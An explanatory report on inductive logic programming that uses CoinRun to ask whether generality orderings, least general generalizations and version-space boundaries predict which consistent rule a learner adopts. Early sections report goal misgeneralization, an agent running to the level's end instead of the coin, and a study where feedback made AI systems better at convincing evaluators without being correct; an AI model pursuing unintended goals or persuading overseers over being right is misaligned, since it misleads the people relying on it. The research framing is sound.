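# Which consistent rule a learner adopts: what the generality orderings of inductive logic programming can predict

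## Why training data leave the rule undecided

CoinRun is a platform video game in which a program learns, by trial and reward, to steer a character past obstacles to a coin. In the standard training levels, the coin is always at the right end, so the rules "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" earn the same reward.

The designers wanted only the first of those, but nothing in the training levels distinguishes it from the second. Whenever a machine learns from a finite set of examples, several rules usually fit them all, and these rules disagree on inputs outside the set. A *consistent rule* is a rule that gives the right answer on every training example. An *unintended rule* is a consistent rule that differs from the designers' rule on some input outside training. A *conflict input* is an input on which two consistent rules disagree, such as a level with the coin in the middle.

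Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning with unusually exact tools for studying sets of rules like these. An ILP system learns logical rules that a person can read, whereas a neural network learns a large table of numbers. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) traces the field's founding to a 1991 paper by Stephen Muggleton. Since then, researchers have worked out when one rule is more general than another and how a learner can search through rules in that order. This report asks whether knowing how the consistent rules are ordered by generality tells us which one a learner adopts. For an ILP system, the answer should lie in its search procedure. It is much less obvious that the ordering has any bearing on which rule a neural network adopts.

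### Four rules for one coin

Each place in a CoinRun level can be described by two yes/no features: whether it has the coin and whether it is the right end. The training levels contain only two of the four possible combinations. The learner receives a reward at the right end, which has the coin, and no reward at places with neither feature.

A rule assigns yes or no to each of the four combinations, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible rules. The training levels fix two of the answers and leave two free. That leaves 2^2 = 4 consistent rules:

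| Rule | Coin at the right end (seen) | Neither (seen) | Coin elsewhere (unseen) | Right end without coin (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin | yes | no | yes | no |
| right end | yes | no | no | yes |
| both | yes | no | no | no |
| either | yes | no | yes | yes |

Each of the last two columns holds two yeses and two noes. The consistent rules split evenly like this on any unseen input, because each can be paired with the rule that differs from it on that input alone. Both rules in a pair fit the training data, and exactly one of them gives yes. With n features and k combinations seen, 2^(2^n − k) consistent rules remain. Ten features make 1,024 combinations, so a learner that has seen 1,000 of them is left with 2^24 rules, almost 17 million, which split evenly on each of the 24 unseen combinations.

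The computer scientist Tom Mitchell concluded in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner cannot classify any input it has not already seen if it allows every possible rule and has no preference beyond consistency with the examples. The rules consistent with the examples split evenly on each unseen input, so neither unanimous agreement nor a majority vote can decide its class. To classify new inputs, the learner needs what Mitchell called a bias, meaning any ground for choosing one generalization over another apart from consistency with the training examples. He used the term neutrally, to include knowledge of the subject and preferences for simple rules or for general ones.

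Some biases shorten the list of candidate rules. ILP researchers use the term *language bias* for limits on which predicates and forms of rule the learner may use. If the learner may use only one feature per rule, "both" and "either" drop out, leaving "coin" and "right end", which still disagree on both conflict inputs. If the right-end feature is also removed, only "coin" is left. The learner will then get new levels right, but only because someone excluded the other rules before learning began.

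### The same rules in logic

ILP rules use the notation of logic programming. A *predicate* names a property or a relation, such as `coin` or `right_end`. A *variable*, written with a capital letter, stands for any object, while a *constant*, such as `a`, stands for a particular one. So `coin(X)` means the coin is at place X, and `coin(a)` means it is at place a.

A *clause* is a logical rule of the form "head if body". The clause `reach(X) :- coin(X)` reads "X is a place to reach if the coin is at X". Each condition in the body is a *literal* (strictly the head counts as a literal too, which will matter for comparing clauses), and a comma between literals means "and". The four consistent rules then look like this:

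```
coin:        reach(X) :- coin(X).
right end:   reach(X) :- right_end(X).
both:        reach(X) :- coin(X), right_end(X).
either:      reach(X) :- coin(X).
             reach(X) :- right_end(X).
```

"Either" takes two clauses, because separate clauses with the same head work as alternatives.

*Background knowledge* is the facts and definitions the learner receives besides the examples. Let a be the right end of a training level and b an ordinary place in it. The background knowledge then contains `coin(a)` and `right_end(a)`, but neither `coin(b)` nor `right_end(b)`. A *substitution* replaces variables with terms. Replacing X with a turns the first clause into `reach(a) :- coin(a)`, and since `coin(a)` is among the facts, `reach(a)` follows. The clause and the facts together *entail* `reach(a)`, which means that `reach(a)` is true in every situation in which they are all true. They do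 not entail `reach(b)`, and ILP usually treats what it cannot prove as false. All four rules give these same results for a and b.

The *coverage* of a rule is the set of inputs for which it gives yes. Two rules can look different and have the same coverage. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, give the example of a rule that requires a number to be both odd and an integer, where the second condition adds nothing. Such differences are harmless here, and training data could never settle them. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) states more generally that a learner scored on its predictions can identify only what a program predicts, not which of several equivalent programs produced the predictions. In the coin example, however, "coin" and "right end" have different coverage. The learner could tell them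 apart from a single well-chosen example, but its training data don't include one.

### What an ILP system has to find

The standard ILP task starts from background knowledge B, a set of positive examples and a set of negative examples. The system has to find a hypothesis H, a set of clauses in the permitted language, such that

- B and H together entail every positive example, and
- B and H together entail no negative example.

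In ILP, a hypothesis is "complete" if it meets the first condition and "consistent" if it meets the second. A rule that is consistent in the sense used for the coin must meet both. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, also require that the background knowledge alone not contradict the negative examples. Nor can it entail all the positive examples, because then there would be nothing to learn.

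Cropper and Dumančić give a small example with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. The background knowledge records who builds lego for a living, who sells houses and who enjoys lego. Of six candidate clauses, only one covers Alice and excludes the other three people: a person is happy if they are a lego builder and enjoy lego. That clause is unique only among these six. The bare fact `happy(alice)` would also fit the examples if the language allowed it, but the two would give different predictions for another lego builder who enjoys lego.

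Real lists of possible rules are far longer than six. Using eight everyday relations on numbers and lists, with at most four literals and four variables per rule, Cropper and colleagues count at least 3,183,545 possible rules. A hypothesis is any set of those rules, so there are at least 2^3,183,545 hypotheses before the learner sees any examples. Many of them are redundant or can never be true, and examples eliminate many more. The consistent rules that remain in the chosen language form what ILP authors call the *version space*, and there is no reason to expect it to contain just one.

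The two conditions of the task do not determine which hypothesis in the version space to choose. Muggleton and De Raedt illustrate this with an expedition that reports a creature, Tweety, with wings and a beak. According to the background knowledge, birds have wings and beaks, and vultures are carnivorous birds. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety is a vulture" both explain the report, but the second also implies that Tweety is a carnivore. An ornithologist would prefer the first. Since both satisfy the logical conditions, Muggleton and De Raedt ask how anyone knows that the vulture hypothesis is more speculative. They conclude that induction has two parts, forming a hypothesis and justifying it. The justification has to come from probabilities or from restrictions on the language, not from deduction.

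### When the skill survives and the goal does not

An agent that has learned an unintended rule may perform perfectly until it meets a conflict input. It may then show *goal misgeneralization*, keeping its skills in the new situation but pursuing a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, a CoinRun agent generally ran to the end of the level even after the researchers moved the coin elsewhere.

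This problem differs from a mistake in the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. The feedback in that experiment favoured the wrong thing. CoinRun's reward has no such flaw. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, specifies that the coin is the only source of reward. The reward matched what the designers wanted, but the levels allowed a learner following another rule to earn the same reward.

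An agent that falls into the first pit of an unfamiliar level has also failed to generalize, but it has lost its skill, and its failure doesn't point towards any particular goal. Langosco and colleagues formalize the difference between this and goal misgeneralization by comparing how probable the agent's path through the new level would be if it were acting to maximize some reward or following some arbitrary fixed policy. They count the case as goal misgeneralization if the first explanation makes the path more probable and the true reward is still low. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any kind of learning system and also requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. Neither test involves examining the system's internals, and Shah and colleagues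 say explicitly that their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result that resembles Mitchell's argument, applied to goals instead of rules. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both make the same behaviour optimal in every training situation. If the goals diverge badly in some other situation, and the training method may produce any agent that does well in training, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside training. CoinRun's standard levels are ambiguous in this sense, since *CoinRun* (2023) treats "get the coin" and "go to the right" as equivalent rewards there.

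That result shows only what may happen. Actual training methods favor some of the agents that fit the training data over others. Langosco and colleagues expect the outcome to depend mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, which are Mitchell's extra ingredient. Shah and colleagues agree, add random effects such as the network's starting values, and concede that the idea of goal misgeneralization "does not predict in advance" which goal training will yield. The idea establishes only that both goals are possible.

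Researchers are therefore looking for a way to predict which rule a learner will adopt. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, sometimes followed by a second such object. They then tested which of two objects each agent reached first, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no training goal had. They could predict much of what the agents chose from the training history, using a small model of how strongly each feature comes to attract the agent. A generality ordering would be a different kind of predictor, since it needs only the rules themselves. No published experiment seems to compare such an ordering directly with the choices of trained networks, so any answer has to combine results from research done for other purposes.

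### A policy is not a clause

Every comparison of this sort requires caution. A CoinRun agent, for example, learns a policy that turns each screen image into a choice of button, and the policy contains no line reading `reach(X) :- right_end(X)`. Langosco and colleagues describe their agent's goal in ordinary words, and the clauses above translate that description.

Translating an agent's behaviour into a clause loses information. In a level with the coin in the middle, no place satisfies the rule "both", but the agent still has to press a button. Two places satisfy "either", and the rule doesn't specify which to visit first. Behaviour also comes in degrees, while a clause can only be true or false of a place. Brown and Young summarized each of their agents by a score for every object, with a larger gap between two scores meaning a more reliable choice. The scores correctly predicted the favoured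 object in about 90% of held-out pairs.

Researchers can sensibly fit clauses to behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) induces rules from recorded sequences of an agent's states and actions. But such rules depend on the predicates that the researcher supplies. Langosco and colleagues point out that their agent might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall, though their further experiments favoured "move right". If we add a predicate for that wall, and in training the wall stands only where the coin does, the same training levels leave 2^6 = 64 consistent rules instead of four.

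## How logic orders rules from general to specific

One rule is more general than another if it gives yes on every input where the other does, and perhaps on others too. "Either" is more general than "coin", and "coin" is more general than "both". Checking coverage directly requires a list of every possible input, which is easy with four combinations of features but impractical in most real problems. The training examples can't replace this list, because all the consistent rules give the same answers on them. ILP researchers therefore compare the rules themselves, by their wording or by what follows from them. A *generality ordering* is a relation that defines when one rule is at least as general as another.

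### Comparing clauses literal by literal

The ordering that ILP systems use most is *θ-subsumption*, on which Gordon Plotkin built a theory of generalization around 1970. It treats a clause as a set of literals. "Reach X if the coin is at X" holds in the same situations as "X is a place to reach, or the coin is not at X", so the conditions in the body enter the set in negated form. With ¬ for "not", two of the coin rules become:

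```
coin:  { reach(X), ¬coin(X) }
both:  { reach(X), ¬coin(X), ¬right_end(X) }
```

Clause C θ-subsumes clause D if some substitution θ for C's variables makes every literal of C a literal of D, written Cθ ⊆ D. C is then at least as general as D. "Coin" subsumes "both" without replacing any variables, because "both" already contains its two literals. "Both" does not subsume "coin", because "coin" has no literal to match `¬right_end(X)`, and a substitution can change variables but not predicates.

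The substitution does more work when a clause links several variables. Hunter (2021), in *Preprocessing in Inductive Logic Programming*, compares three candidate rules for palindromes, words that read the same in both directions:

```
C1:  palindrome(A) :- first(A,B), middle(A,C), last(A,B).
C2:  palindrome(A) :- first(A,C), middle(A,B).
C3:  palindrome(A) :- first(A,B), last(A,B).
```

C2 subsumes C1 because swapping B and C in C2 turns its body into `first(A,B), middle(A,C)`, and C1 contains both literals. C2 and C3 are *incomparable*, meaning neither subsumes the other, because each has a condition the other lacks, C2 on the middle and C3 on the last letter.

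A check can also fail when all the predicates match. Suppose we loosen C3 to `palindrome(A) :- first(A,B), last(A,C)`, which requires only that the word have a first and a last letter. The loosened rule subsumes C3, since replacing C with B gives C3. For C3 to subsume the loosened rule, θ would have to leave B unchanged to match `first(A,B)` and replace B with C to match `last(A,C)`. No single substitution does both, so C3, which requires the same letter at both ends, is strictly more specific.

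Papers use different symbols for this ordering. Plotkin used ≤ for "subsumes", and *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* (2025) does the same, so the more general rule is on the "smaller" side. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf, in *Least Generalizations and Greatest Specializations of Sets of Clauses*, chose ⪰ so that the more general clause would be on the "larger" side. From here on, "higher" always means "more general".

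θ-subsumption is reflexive (every clause subsumes itself) and transitive (if C subsumes D and D subsumes E, then C subsumes E). A relation with these two properties is a *quasi-order*. It allows two differently worded clauses to subsume each other, as in this pair from Idestam-Almquist's *Generalization of Clauses under Implication*:

```
p(X) :- q(X,X).
p(X) :- q(X,Y), q(Y,X), q(X,X).
```

If `q(X,Y)` means that an arrow runs from X to Y, the shorter rule requires an arrow from X to itself. The longer rule also requires some Y with arrows to and from X, but any X with an arrow to itself already meets that condition, because Y can be X itself. Clauses that subsume each other are *equivalent*, and we can treat them as a single point in the ordering.

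### When one clause implies another without subsuming it

A clause C *implies* a clause D if C entails D. Idestam-Almquist calls this the most natural basis for generalization, since ILP already defines its task by what follows logically from a hypothesis. If C subsumes D, then C also implies D. The reverse can fail when a clause is *recursive*, meaning that the predicate in its head also appears in its body. Let `s(X)` stand for the number after X:

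```
C:  number(s(X)) :- number(X).
D:  number(s(s(X))) :- number(X).
```

C implies D, because applying C twice leads from X to the number two places later. But C does not subsume D. To match the heads, θ would have to replace X with `s(X)`, which would change the body of C to `number(s(X))`, and D does not contain that literal.

Recursive clauses can cause the same problem even when they contain no functions such as s. Idestam-Almquist considers `p(X,Y,Z) :- p(Y,Z,X)` and `p(X,Y,Z) :- p(Z,X,Y)`, which rotate three arguments in opposite directions. Applying either clause twice has the same effect as applying the other once, so each clause implies the other, but neither subsumes the other.

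The *subsumption theorem*, which Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf use throughout their proofs, shows why recursion can make implication differ from subsumption. Except for clauses that are true whatever the facts, C implies D only if C subsumes D or chaining C with itself produces a clause that subsumes D. A clause that is not recursive cannot chain with itself, so for such clauses implication and subsumption agree. The coin rules are not recursive, since `reach` never appears in a body.

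Implication is also much harder to test than subsumption. A program can decide whether C subsumes D by trying every way of mapping C's variables to the terms in D. The number of mappings is finite but can be large. Ten variables and ten terms, for example, allow 10^10 mappings. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed substitution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Implication between clauses is *undecidable*, which means that no procedure can give the right answer for every pair. This is true even for Horn clauses, which include all the rules above. One researcher had claimed the opposite, but others disproved the claim in 1992. Implication is decidable if the clauses contain no functions.

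Background knowledge adds a further ordering. C implies D *relative to* background knowledge if C and the background knowledge together imply D. The facts in the coin example, `coin(a)` and `right_end(a)`, don't change how the rules compare, because they concern only one place. But if someone adds the general rule `coin(X) :- right_end(X)`, which puts a coin at every right end, then "coin" implies "right end", because any place that is the right end has the coin and is therefore a place to reach. If someone adds the converse rule as well, all four consistent rules become equivalent. These two additions are true of the training levels but not of the levels with the coin in the middle, and with them the ordering would no longer show the difference that the designers care about.

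Relative implication is also undecidable, and it is harder to work with because a proof may use any combination of the clause and the background knowledge. Lisi (2010), in *Inductive Logic Programming in Databases*, describes a variant called generalized subsumption, which takes background knowledge into account. It is decidable in Datalog, a logic language without functions, but undecidable in general, which Lisi gives as one reason why most ILP systems use θ-subsumption.

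### Least generalizations and greatest specializations

A cautious learner generalizes its examples as little as possible. The *least generalization* of a set of clauses is a clause that lies above all of them and below every other clause that does so. Many authors call it the *least general generalization*, or lgg. Conversely, the *greatest specialization* of a set of clauses lies below all of them and above every other clause that does so. If every finite set of clauses has both, the ordering forms a *lattice*.

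Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf worked out where these clauses exist. Horn clauses allow at most one conclusion, whereas general clauses allow several alternative conclusions, as in "X is a place to reach or a place to avoid if the coin is at X".

| Ordering | Least generalization, Horn clauses | Greatest specialization, Horn clauses | Least generalization, general clauses | Greatest specialization, general clauses |
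|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ-subsumption | always | always | always | always |
| Implication | not always | not always | always, if function-free | always |
| Relative implication | not always | not always | not always | always |

Two Horn clauses can lack a least generalization under implication, and the example again involves counting. One rule goes from X to the number two places later, and the other goes from X to the number three places later. The one-step rule `number(s(X)) :- number(X)` implies both. So does `number(s(s(Y))) :- number(X)`, which makes everything from two onwards a number if anything is. Neither of these generalizations implies the other, and no Horn clause that implies both original rules is more specific than either, so the learner has two minimal generalizations and no least one.

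Even when a least generalization under implication exists, it may be impractical to compute. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf's algorithm for finding it goes through every set of clauses that can be built from the available symbols. With only three possible atoms (un-negated literals), there are already 2^64 such sets.

θ-subsumption always has an answer, but sometimes a poor one. Idestam-Almquist takes two clauses about particular numbers: 1 is a number if 0 is, and 3 is a number if 1 is. Under implication their least generalization is the sensible rule `number(s(X)) :- number(X)`. Under subsumption it is `number(s(X)) :- number(Y)`, by which the successor of anything at all is a number so long as some number exists. Two learners could follow the same cautious policy on the same clauses and still end up with different rules, because they measure caution by different orderings.

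### The coin rules in order

"Either" has two clauses, so comparing it with the other rules requires a way to order whole programs. Hunter uses the standard ordering, in which program T1 subsumes program T2 if every clause in T2 is subsumed by some clause in T1. "Either" contains the clauses of both "coin" and "right end", so it subsumes each of those rules. "Coin" does not subsume "either", because its clause does not subsume the one about the right end. Adding a clause therefore makes a program more general, whereas adding a condition to a clause makes the program more specific.

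Cropper and colleagues also use a simpler relation, which only checks whether one rule's body contains the other's when the heads are the same. That is enough for the three single-clause rules here. "Both" contains the body of "coin" and the body of "right end", and neither of those contains the other. The four rules therefore form a diamond:

```
              either
             /      \
          coin    right end
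             \      /
               both
```

The position of a rule relative to the intended one determines what kind of mistake it can make. In the table, the designers intend "coin":

| Rule | Coin elsewhere | Right end without coin | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| either | yes | yes | a wrong yes at the right end |
| coin | yes | no | none |
| right end | no | yes | a wrong no at the coin and a wrong yes at the right end |
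| both | no | no | a wrong no at the coin |

In other cases too, a consistent rule that is more general than the intended one can err only by answering yes when it should answer no, and a more specific one only by answering no when it should answer yes. If each rule covers cases the other doesn't, the learned rule makes both kinds of mistake. An engineer who knew only that a system had learned a more general rule than intended could therefore predict that any mistakes would be wrong yes answers.

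The top of the diamond depends on the language bias. Suppose the learner may use only one clause, and we ask for the least generalization of "coin" and "right end" under subsumption. Its literals must find a match in both clauses, and the clauses have only `reach(X)` in common. The result is a clause with an empty body:

```
reach(X).
```

Under this clause, every place counts as one to reach. *Relational Learning*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes such a clause as the most general hypothesis, which implies the negative examples as well as the positive ones. Here it covers the negative example b. "Either" is also more general than the same two rules, but it does not cover b.

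Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf trace the difference to the form of a clause. In full first-order logic, the least generalization of two statements is their conjunction, the statement that both are true. But the conjunction of two clauses is usually not a clause, so a learner restricted to single clauses has to find another clause that implies them both. "Either" is the conjunction of the two rules here, since it asserts both rules at once. Among Horn clauses, the greatest specialization of the two rules is the single clause "both", so the same difficulty does not arise.

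### The boundaries of the version space

The ordering also allows a compact description of the version space of consistent rules, and Mitchell proposed storing only its boundaries. The *general boundary* G holds the consistent rules for which no consistent rule is more general, and the *specific boundary* S holds those for which none is more specific. These boundaries are enough to describe the version space because, as *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* in the same textbook states, a rule belongs to the version space if and only if it lies on or between them.

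One direction of the argument is that any rule between two consistent rules is also consistent. It covers every positive example because it covers everything the more specific rule covers, and it excludes every negative example because it excludes everything the more general rule excludes.

Mitchell's *candidate elimination* algorithm moves the boundaries towards each other as examples arrive. In the coin example, suppose the learner may use one clause with neither, one or both of the two features. The algorithm starts with G at "reach everything" and S at "reach nothing". The positive example a raises S to "both", the most specific rule that covers a. The negative example b rules out "reach everything", so the algorithm replaces it with the most general rules that exclude b, "coin" and "right end". The algorithm stops with S = {both} and G = {coin, right end}. If the language also allows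 two clauses, "either" is more general than those two rules and becomes the only member of G.

In the textbook's example, a person reads some articles and skips others, and each article has four yes/no features. After five articles, two rules remain: the person reads crime articles, or the person reads crime articles that are not local. These rules differ only on local crime articles, so the learner can classify every other article, although it has seen just five of the sixteen possible combinations of features.

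Most of that knowledge comes from the language bias, which allows only conjunctions of features. If the language allows every possible rule, S always contains the rule that gives yes only on the positive examples already seen, and G contains the rule that gives yes on everything except the negative examples already seen. The two rules disagree on every unseen input. The coin's diamond has this shape, with "both" and "either" as the extremes, and it is another form of Mitchell's argument that a learner needs bias.

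In richer languages a boundary may not exist. *Extremal Fitting Problems for Conjunctive Queries* (ten Cate, Dalmau and colleagues, 2022) studies conjunctive queries, which correspond to ILP programs with one non-recursive rule. If any query fits the examples, there is a most specific one that fits, but there may be no most general one. In one case from the paper, there are no positive examples and the only negative example is a network of two points with arrows in both directions. A query fits if the pattern it describes contains a cycle of odd length. A ring of nine points can wrap three times around a triangle, because different variables may stand for the same point. Every network that satisfies the triangle query therefore also satisfies the nine-point query, so the nine-point query is more general. A longer ring can be more general still, and the sequence never ends.

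Even when a boundary exists, it can be too large to use. For some collections of examples whose total size grows only polynomially with a number n, ten Cate and colleagues show that any complete list of most general queries has at least 2^(2^n) members, which is over four billion for n = 5. The specific boundary is easier to compute if the learner may combine several queries as alternatives, but it then merely lists the positive examples.

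### What the ordering leaves undecided

The boundaries show which rules are possible, but a learner has to return one rule. It could always return the most specific consistent rule, or always the most general. In *Extremal Fitting CQs do not Generalize*, ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023) tested such policies against the standard criterion of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A learner meets this criterion if, given enough random examples, it returns with high probability a rule that makes few mistakes on further examples from the same source. The learner is *sample-efficient* if the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with the accuracy required and the size of the problem.

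For conjunctive queries, a learner that always returns a most specific consistent query is provably not sample-efficient, and neither is one that returns a most general consistent query whenever one exists. A learner that always returns the smallest consistent query is sample-efficient. These are worst-case results that depend on queries with many linked variables. For plain conjunctions of yes/no features, the shortest consistent rule is also a most general one, so preferring short rules need not conflict with preferring general ones.

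Even the positive result does not predict which rule a learner will adopt in CoinRun. PAC learning measures mistakes on inputs from the same source as the training examples, and all four rules make no mistakes on standard CoinRun levels. A preference for small rules does not decide between "coin" and "right end" either, because each has one condition.

The ordering also can't separate the two middle rules. If we swap the words "coin" and "right end" throughout the example, the training data, the diamond and its boundaries stay the same, except that these two rules change places. A prediction that uses only the ordering must therefore treat them alike, so it gives no reason to expect that Langosco and colleagues' agent would run to the end of the level rather than to the coin. An ILP system limited to one condition per rule has the same tie. Something outside the ordering has to break it,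 perhaps just which feature the system tries first.

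## Least general generalization: keeping every shared feature

A learner that always takes the most specific consistent rule avoids the tie between "coin" and "right end". In the coin example, that rule is "both". In a language with many predicates and variables, the learner has to compute the rule, which is the least general generalization (lgg) of its positive examples. Gordon Plotkin and John Reynolds each published an algorithm for this in 1970. According to *A functional reconstruction of anti-unification* (Østvold, 2004), the two algorithms were similar and each author proved his own correct.

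Plotkin (1970), in *A Note on Inductive Generalization*, starts from two observations about heated iron and the conclusion that a sensible method should draw from them:

```
observed:    melted(bit1) :- bit_of_iron(bit1), heated(bit1,419).
observed:    melted(bit2) :- bit_of_iron(bit2), heated(bit2,419).
conclusion:  melted(X)    :- bit_of_iron(X), heated(X,419).
```

The two bits of iron have different names, so a variable replaces them. The temperature is the same both times, so it stays in the rule, and the rule gives no prediction for iron at 450°C. (Real iron melts at about 1,538°C, and 419°C is close to the melting point of zinc, but the algorithm only compares symbols.)

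### From terms to clauses

The algorithm starts with terms, the smallest parts of a clause, and works upwards. A *term* is a constant, a variable, or a function applied to other terms, such as `s(0)`.

1. To generalize two terms, keep them if they are identical. If they begin with the same function, keep the function and generalize its arguments one by one. Otherwise replace the pair with a new variable, and use that variable again wherever the same pair turns up.
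2. To generalize two atoms, keep the predicate and generalize the arguments. Atoms with different predicates have no lgg, and neither do a negated atom and an un-negated one.
3. To generalize two clauses, take every literal of the first with every literal of the second, generalize each compatible pair, and collect the results.

Reusing variables in step 1 preserves links between arguments. Suppose Ann's mother trusts Ann and Bob's mother trusts Bob, written `trusts(mother(ann),ann)` and `trusts(mother(bob),bob)`. The pair (ann, bob) occurs twice and gets the same variable both times, so the lgg is `trusts(mother(X),X)`, meaning that everyone's mother trusts them. With a fresh variable each time, the result would be `trusts(mother(X),Y)`, meaning that everyone's mother trusts everybody.

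Step 3 has to consider every pair of literals because it isn't known in advance which ones correspond. Suppose some clause E subsumes both of the original clauses. Each literal of E then matches a literal in the first clause and a literal in the second. The algorithm has generalized that pair, so the literal of E also matches the pair's generalization in the result. Since the algorithm names variables consistently, these matches combine into one substitution, and E subsumes the result. Therefore, no clause more specific than the result can subsume both original clauses.

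### Two trains

Suppose a learner has to find out what makes a train eastbound, and has descriptions of two eastbound trains with two cars each:

```
eastbound(t1) :- has_car(t1,a1), short(a1), closed(a1),
                 has_car(t1,a2), long(a2).
eastbound(t2) :- has_car(t2,b1), short(b1), closed(b1),
                 has_car(t2,b2), short(b2).
```

Each clause has six literals, counting the head, which makes 36 pairs. Only eight of these are compatible:

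| Train 1 | Train 2 | Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| `eastbound(t1)` | `eastbound(t2)` | `eastbound(T)` |
| `has_car(t1,a1)` | `has_car(t2,b1)` | `has_car(T,X)` |
| `has_car(t1,a1)` | `has_car(t2,b2)` | `has_car(T,Y)` |
| `has_car(t1,a2)` | `has_car(t2,b1)` | `has_car(T,Z)` |
| `has_car(t1,a2)` | `has_car(t2,b2)` | `has_car(T,W)` |
| `short(a1)` | `short(b1)` | `short(X)` |
| `short(a1)` | `short(b2)` | `short(Y)` |
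| `closed(a1)` | `closed(b1)` | `closed(X)` |

The literal `long(a2)` has no partner, so it disappears. The other results form the clause

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,X), has_car(T,Y), has_car(T,Z), has_car(T,W),
                short(X), short(Y), closed(X).
```

Much of this is redundant. Plotkin's method for shortening a clause looks for a substitution that turns the whole clause into a part of itself, keeps that part, and repeats until no such substitution exists. If we replace Z and W with X, their two literals turn into `has_car(T,X)`, which is already there. Replacing Y with X does the same for `has_car(T,Y)` and `short(Y)`. That leaves

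```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,X), short(X), closed(X).
```

In words, a train is eastbound if it has a car that is both short and closed. Removing any further literal would make the rule more general.

Both trains also have exactly two cars, yet the rule covers a train with one. Different variables may stand for the same car, so four `has_car` literals don't require four cars, or even two. The lgg keeps every shared feature that the vocabulary can express, so if the descriptions had included `cars(t1,2)` and `cars(t2,2)`, the rule would have required `cars(T,2)`.

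Plotkin's worked example is a game on a board with two squares. In the two example positions, the first player wins with a cross in both squares, and with a cross in the first and a nought in the second. After reduction, their lgg is the rule that a position is won if the first square has a cross and the second has something in it. Plotkin calls this "fairly reasonable" given the evidence, but the rule requires something in the second square only because neither example left it empty.

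### Adding background facts

Two examples may share a feature that neither description mentions. Lecture slides from the University of New South Wales illustrate this with two clauses about cuddly pets, one for fluffy dogs and one for fluffy cats. Their lgg is "X is a cuddly pet if X is fluffy", which would also cover a fluffy slipper. If the background knowledge contains rules that dogs and cats are pets, the learner can first add `pet(X)` to both clauses. The lgg then requires X to be both fluffy and a pet.

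The *relative lgg* adds background facts to each example before generalizing. This usually gives a more specific rule, because the examples have more facts to share, but some of the extra conditions may not be sensible. Boytcheva and Markov (2002), in *An algorithm for inducing least generalization under relative implication*, use a version of the cuddly pet example in which the dog is also small and the background knowledge includes the rule that cats are small. Their algorithm produces the rule that a cuddly pet is a small, fluffy pet, so a large fluffy dog no longer qualifies.

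The best-known system built on relative lggs is Golem, from Muggleton and Feng (1990), in *Efficient Induction of Logic Programs*. The construction it uses works as follows for the coin. Let a1 and a2 be the right ends of two training levels. The background knowledge has four facts: `coin(a1)`, `coin(a2)`, `right_end(a1)` and `right_end(a2)`. All four go into the body of both examples, `reach(a1)` and `reach(a2)`, and the lgg is

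```
reach(X) :- coin(a1), coin(a2), coin(X), coin(Y),
            right_end(a1), right_end(a2), right_end(X), right_end(Y).
```

X replaces the pair (a1, a2), and Y replaces the pair (a2, a1). The conditions on a1 and a2 are known facts, so they exclude nothing. The conditions on Y exclude nothing either, because a1 always satisfies them. Dropping all of these conditions leaves `reach(X) :- coin(X), right_end(X)`, the rule "both".

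### How the clauses grow, and how Golem limits them

The lgg of two clauses with m and n literals can have m·n literals if all of them use the same predicate with the same sign. Plotkin mentions descriptions of noughts and crosses with nine such literals each, and their lgg has at least 81 before reduction. To shorten it, a program must test whether a clause of 81 literals subsumes one of 80, and subsumption tests can be very slow.

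Each further example multiplies the length again, so k examples of m literals each can give an lgg of m^k literals. For relative lggs, Muggleton (1995), in *Inverse Entailment and Progol*, puts the worst case at (n + 1)^k literals for n background facts and k examples, so nine facts and six examples can give a million literals. If the background knowledge contains general rules instead of a finite list of facts, there may be no finite relative lgg at all. Golem therefore converts general rules into the particular facts that follow from them within a user-chosen number of derivation steps.

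To keep the clauses short, Golem also restricts its language to *ij-determinate* clauses. A clause is determinate if fixing the variables in its head leaves at most one possible value for each new variable in its body. The condition `father(X,F)` qualifies because a person X has only one father F. The number i limits a variable's depth, which is its distance from the head. F is at depth 1, and F's father would be at depth 2. The number j limits how many variables a literal may contain. Because each person has at most one father, the learner avoids the multiplication that comes from pairing each candidate in one example with each candidate in the next. Muggleton and De Raedt report that a unique, finite relative lgg exists under this restriction.

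The restriction excludes some good rules. A train can have many cars, so `has_car(T,X)` is not determinate, and Golem could not express the train rule above. It could use `first_car(T,X)` and `next_car(X,W)` instead. If a1 and b1 are the front cars, the lgg becomes "the first car is short and closed, and another car follows it". This rule rejects a train whose short, closed car comes second. Muggleton notes that the restriction also proved unsuitable for one of Golem's real applications, deciding how finely to divide a structure for engineering calculations.

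### Why the mistakes are omissions

The most specific consistent rule has a guarantee that is easiest to prove for plain conjunctions. Let each input have or lack each of n features, and let each rule list the features an input must have. The most specific rule S that covers the positive examples lists every feature they all share. Suppose the designers' rule T is also a conjunction.

- T covers every positive example, so all of them have every feature on T's list.
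- S lists all the features that the positive examples share, so it includes everything on T's list.
- Any input that satisfies S therefore satisfies T.

S lies inside T, so it may miss inputs that T covers but never accepts an input that T rejects. S also rejects every negative example, since T does.

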